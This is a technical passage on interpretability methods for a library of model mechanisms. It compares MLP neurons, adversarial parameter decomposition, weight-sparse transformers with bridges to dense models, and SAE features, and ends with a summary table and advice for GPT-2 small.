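Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them, and this was also true of the Qwen3, OLMo and Granite families. For Goodfire's model, inneratom-ai calculated that the real share was about 18 per cent, because Tigges and colleagues had left untouched a shared MLP that processes every token. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models assign tokens to experts.

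These counts are compatible with a circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because those neurons only have to preserve the difference between "is" and "are" while everything else stays at its average. The 14,000 have to preserve the model's prediction of every possible next token. A library can start with the short lists of neurons for individual tasks, but covering everything a small model does would take many more.

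#### What a neuron writes

A neuron's output is easier to describe than its input because the neuron always writes along the same direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, used this to explain why some neurons look polysemantic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes "John" a more likely output both in a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two texts have little else in common, and an automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

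One study found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases sampled. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact. An entry for recalling a fact would therefore have to list a group of neurons, even if each one has a clear label.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful without further training. The neurons they selected steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

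A library built from neurons would have no reconstruction error and would not depend on an SAE's random seed or on feature numbers specific to one SAE. Each entry would refer to a part of the model that anyone with the weights can find. However, the library would not fully describe the residual stream that attention heads read. A neuron's output direction can replace an SAE feature in a QK or OV table, but token embeddings and earlier heads also write to the stream, and a list of neurons omits their contributions. The good results with neurons also come mostly from large models with gated neurons, so someone would have to repeat them on GPT-2 small.

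### Splitting the weights into components

A model may spread one step of its computation over several neurons or attention heads. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find these steps in the weights without assuming that each one fits inside a single neuron or head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) applied a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

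It writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces and a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W=\sum_{c}u_c v_c^\top+\Delta$$

Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but its directions must be at right angles to each other. VPD doesn't require this, and it can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns. It can therefore handle a model that represents features in superposition.

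A sum like this has endlessly many solutions, and VPD looks for one in which each token needs as few subcomponents as possible. While it learns the subcomponents, it also trains a separate network to give each of them a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at every token. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$, chosen from the range

$$g_c\le m_c\le 1$$

and runs the original model with the altered weights. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays as it is, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from zero to full. The training penalises any change in the model's predictions and any importance above zero, so the number of necessary subcomponents falls until removing more would harm the output.

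#### Why the ablations are adversarial

VPD treats subcomponents as unnecessary on a given text only if the model's predictions stay the same whichever of them are removed. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to the value along a direction and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary under a simpler test that only removed them together. But removing only one changes the value by 3, so VPD treats both as necessary, and an account of the model on that text has to include them.

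With 1,000 unneeded subcomponents there are $2^{1000}$ ways to keep or remove them, and a random sample is unlikely to include the most harmful ones. So VPD also uses gradients to search for the ablations that damage the predictions most, then trains the subcomponents so that these ablations do less damage. An earlier version of the method used only random ablations. Other researchers had applied that version to a single layer of GPT-2 small, but they did not test the result against ablations chosen to do damage.

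This requirement should also prevent absorption, such as when an SAE's "starts with S" feature stays inactive on "short". Suppose VPD assigned a general "starts with S" subcomponent an importance of 0 on that word. The adversary could then switch the subcomponent on or off. If the subcomponent contributes to the spelling of "short", one of those choices would change the model's output and increase the training loss.

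One more penalty keeps unrelated mechanisms apart. Two subcomponents that write the same direction can merge into one, since

$$u\,v_1^\top+u\,v_2^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2)^\top$$

The merged piece still reads one direction and writes one, even if $v_1$ and $v_2$ matter on completely different texts. VPD therefore penalises a subcomponent slightly more than twice as much if it is needed twice as often, which favours keeping $v_1$ and $v_2$ separate. Braun and colleagues aren't confident that this is the best way to define simplicity.

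#### Attention and MLPs together

Transcoders replace only MLPs, so researchers have had to design separate replacements for attention, such as Lorsa. VPD treats both kinds of layer alike because it changes only the weight matrices. The softmax and the neurons' nonlinear functions run as they do in the original model, so no other network has to imitate them.

A subcomponent of an attention matrix can also span several heads. Braun and colleagues found specialised subcomponents of this kind that combined to perform interpretable computations. The method is therefore a promising way to find computations that several heads share, which a library with one entry per head would miss.

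In their comparisons, VPD balanced sparsity and accuracy better than per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained in the standard way. Its subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features and showed less splitting. The researchers also built attribution graphs from the subcomponents and used what they learned to edit the model's weights, changing how it predicts emoticons. An entry based on weights can support such an edit directly, whereas a transcoder feature has no single counterpart in the model's parameters.

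All these results come from one small model and from the team that developed the method. A subcomponent is also smaller than an operator, because it belongs to a single matrix, while even a simple copying step needs pieces of a head's QK and OV maps. Braun and colleagues developed a way to cluster subcomponents but rarely used it, so the builder would still have to do most of the grouping. Earlier researchers recovered induction heads with parameter decomposition, though in a toy model trained for that purpose.

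### Training models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead of the method of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections, which made the models less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

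The units are the model's own neurons, the individual numbers inside attention heads, and the coordinates of the residual stream, which the paper calls channels. To find a circuit, the team learned a mask that fixes as many of these units as possible at their average values while the model still does the task well. On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary text.

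One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. This is close to a complete operator entry, because it specifies what the head attends to and what it copies. The model could still do the task with only this circuit, but not after the circuit's few connections were cut.

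Another circuit measures how deeply a Python list is nested to determine whether the model should write one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text, so the average gets smaller as the list gets longer, even when the nesting stays the same. From this description of the circuit, the team correctly predicted that long lists would cause the model to make mistakes, a failure that the original prompts didn't show.

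Making the weights sparser reduces what a model of a given size can do. Larger models improve this trade-off, but keeping their circuits interpretable was difficult beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The sparse models also need about 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability.

#### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A library built from a sparse model describes only that model. To explain an existing dense model, the team trained a sparse model and connections between the two, called bridges. At each layer, one map converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. The training encourages the two models to give the same predictions, even when a run starts in one and continues in the other.

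The researchers then changed a readable part of the sparse model, such as the channel for the type of quotation mark, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model's choice of closing mark shifted in the expected direction. They describe these results as preliminary.

Like a transcoder, a bridged model is a second network trained to imitate the first, so it raises the same doubt. It might match the dense model at every layer but calculate the values differently in between. This is less likely than if the bridges compared only the final outputs, because they compare the models at many points inside. A builder would still have to test each operator by intervening in the dense model.

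### Comparing the four choices

| Units | Extra training | Treatment of attention | Use on an existing model | Evidence of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features and whole heads | An SAE at each site, though several small models have public ones | Explains both where heads attend and what they copy, but shared jobs are hard to find | Yes | Some precise interventions succeed, but features vary with the seed and part of each activation is missing |
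| MLP neurons | None | Leaves it out, or needs a separate method | Yes | No reconstruction error, and about 200 neurons reproduce subject-verb agreement in an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Weight subcomponents | A decomposition of every matrix | Same method as for MLPs, and can span several heads | Yes, but so far only a 67-million-parameter language model in full | Withstands ablations chosen to do damage, in tests by its developers |
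| Weight-sparse models | A whole new model | Circuits include single channels inside heads | Only through a bridge | Small circuits are both sufficient and necessary on simple coding tasks, but only in the sparse model |

In *Thinking in Silico*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, predicts that researchers will combine several tools. He expects them to use parameter decomposition for attention, study MLPs more or less as they are because MLPs are already fairly sparse, and use a method whose features can have several dimensions for the residual stream. Goodfire develops some of these tools, but his forecast fits the table, since neurons are weakest on attention and parameter decomposition seems strongest there.

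Fewer of these options are practical for GPT-2 small, because nobody has published a full parameter decomposition of it and a weight-sparse counterpart would have to be trained from scratch. Neurons take almost no extra work to add to a pipeline that already uses SAE features and heads. A builder can trace the same behaviour through both transcoder features and neurons, then look for an intervention for which the two explanations predict different results. In the greater-than task, for example, tracing through features suggested a preference for large numbers, while tracing through neurons showed a dependence on the starting year. Changing only the starting year would show which description to put in the library.
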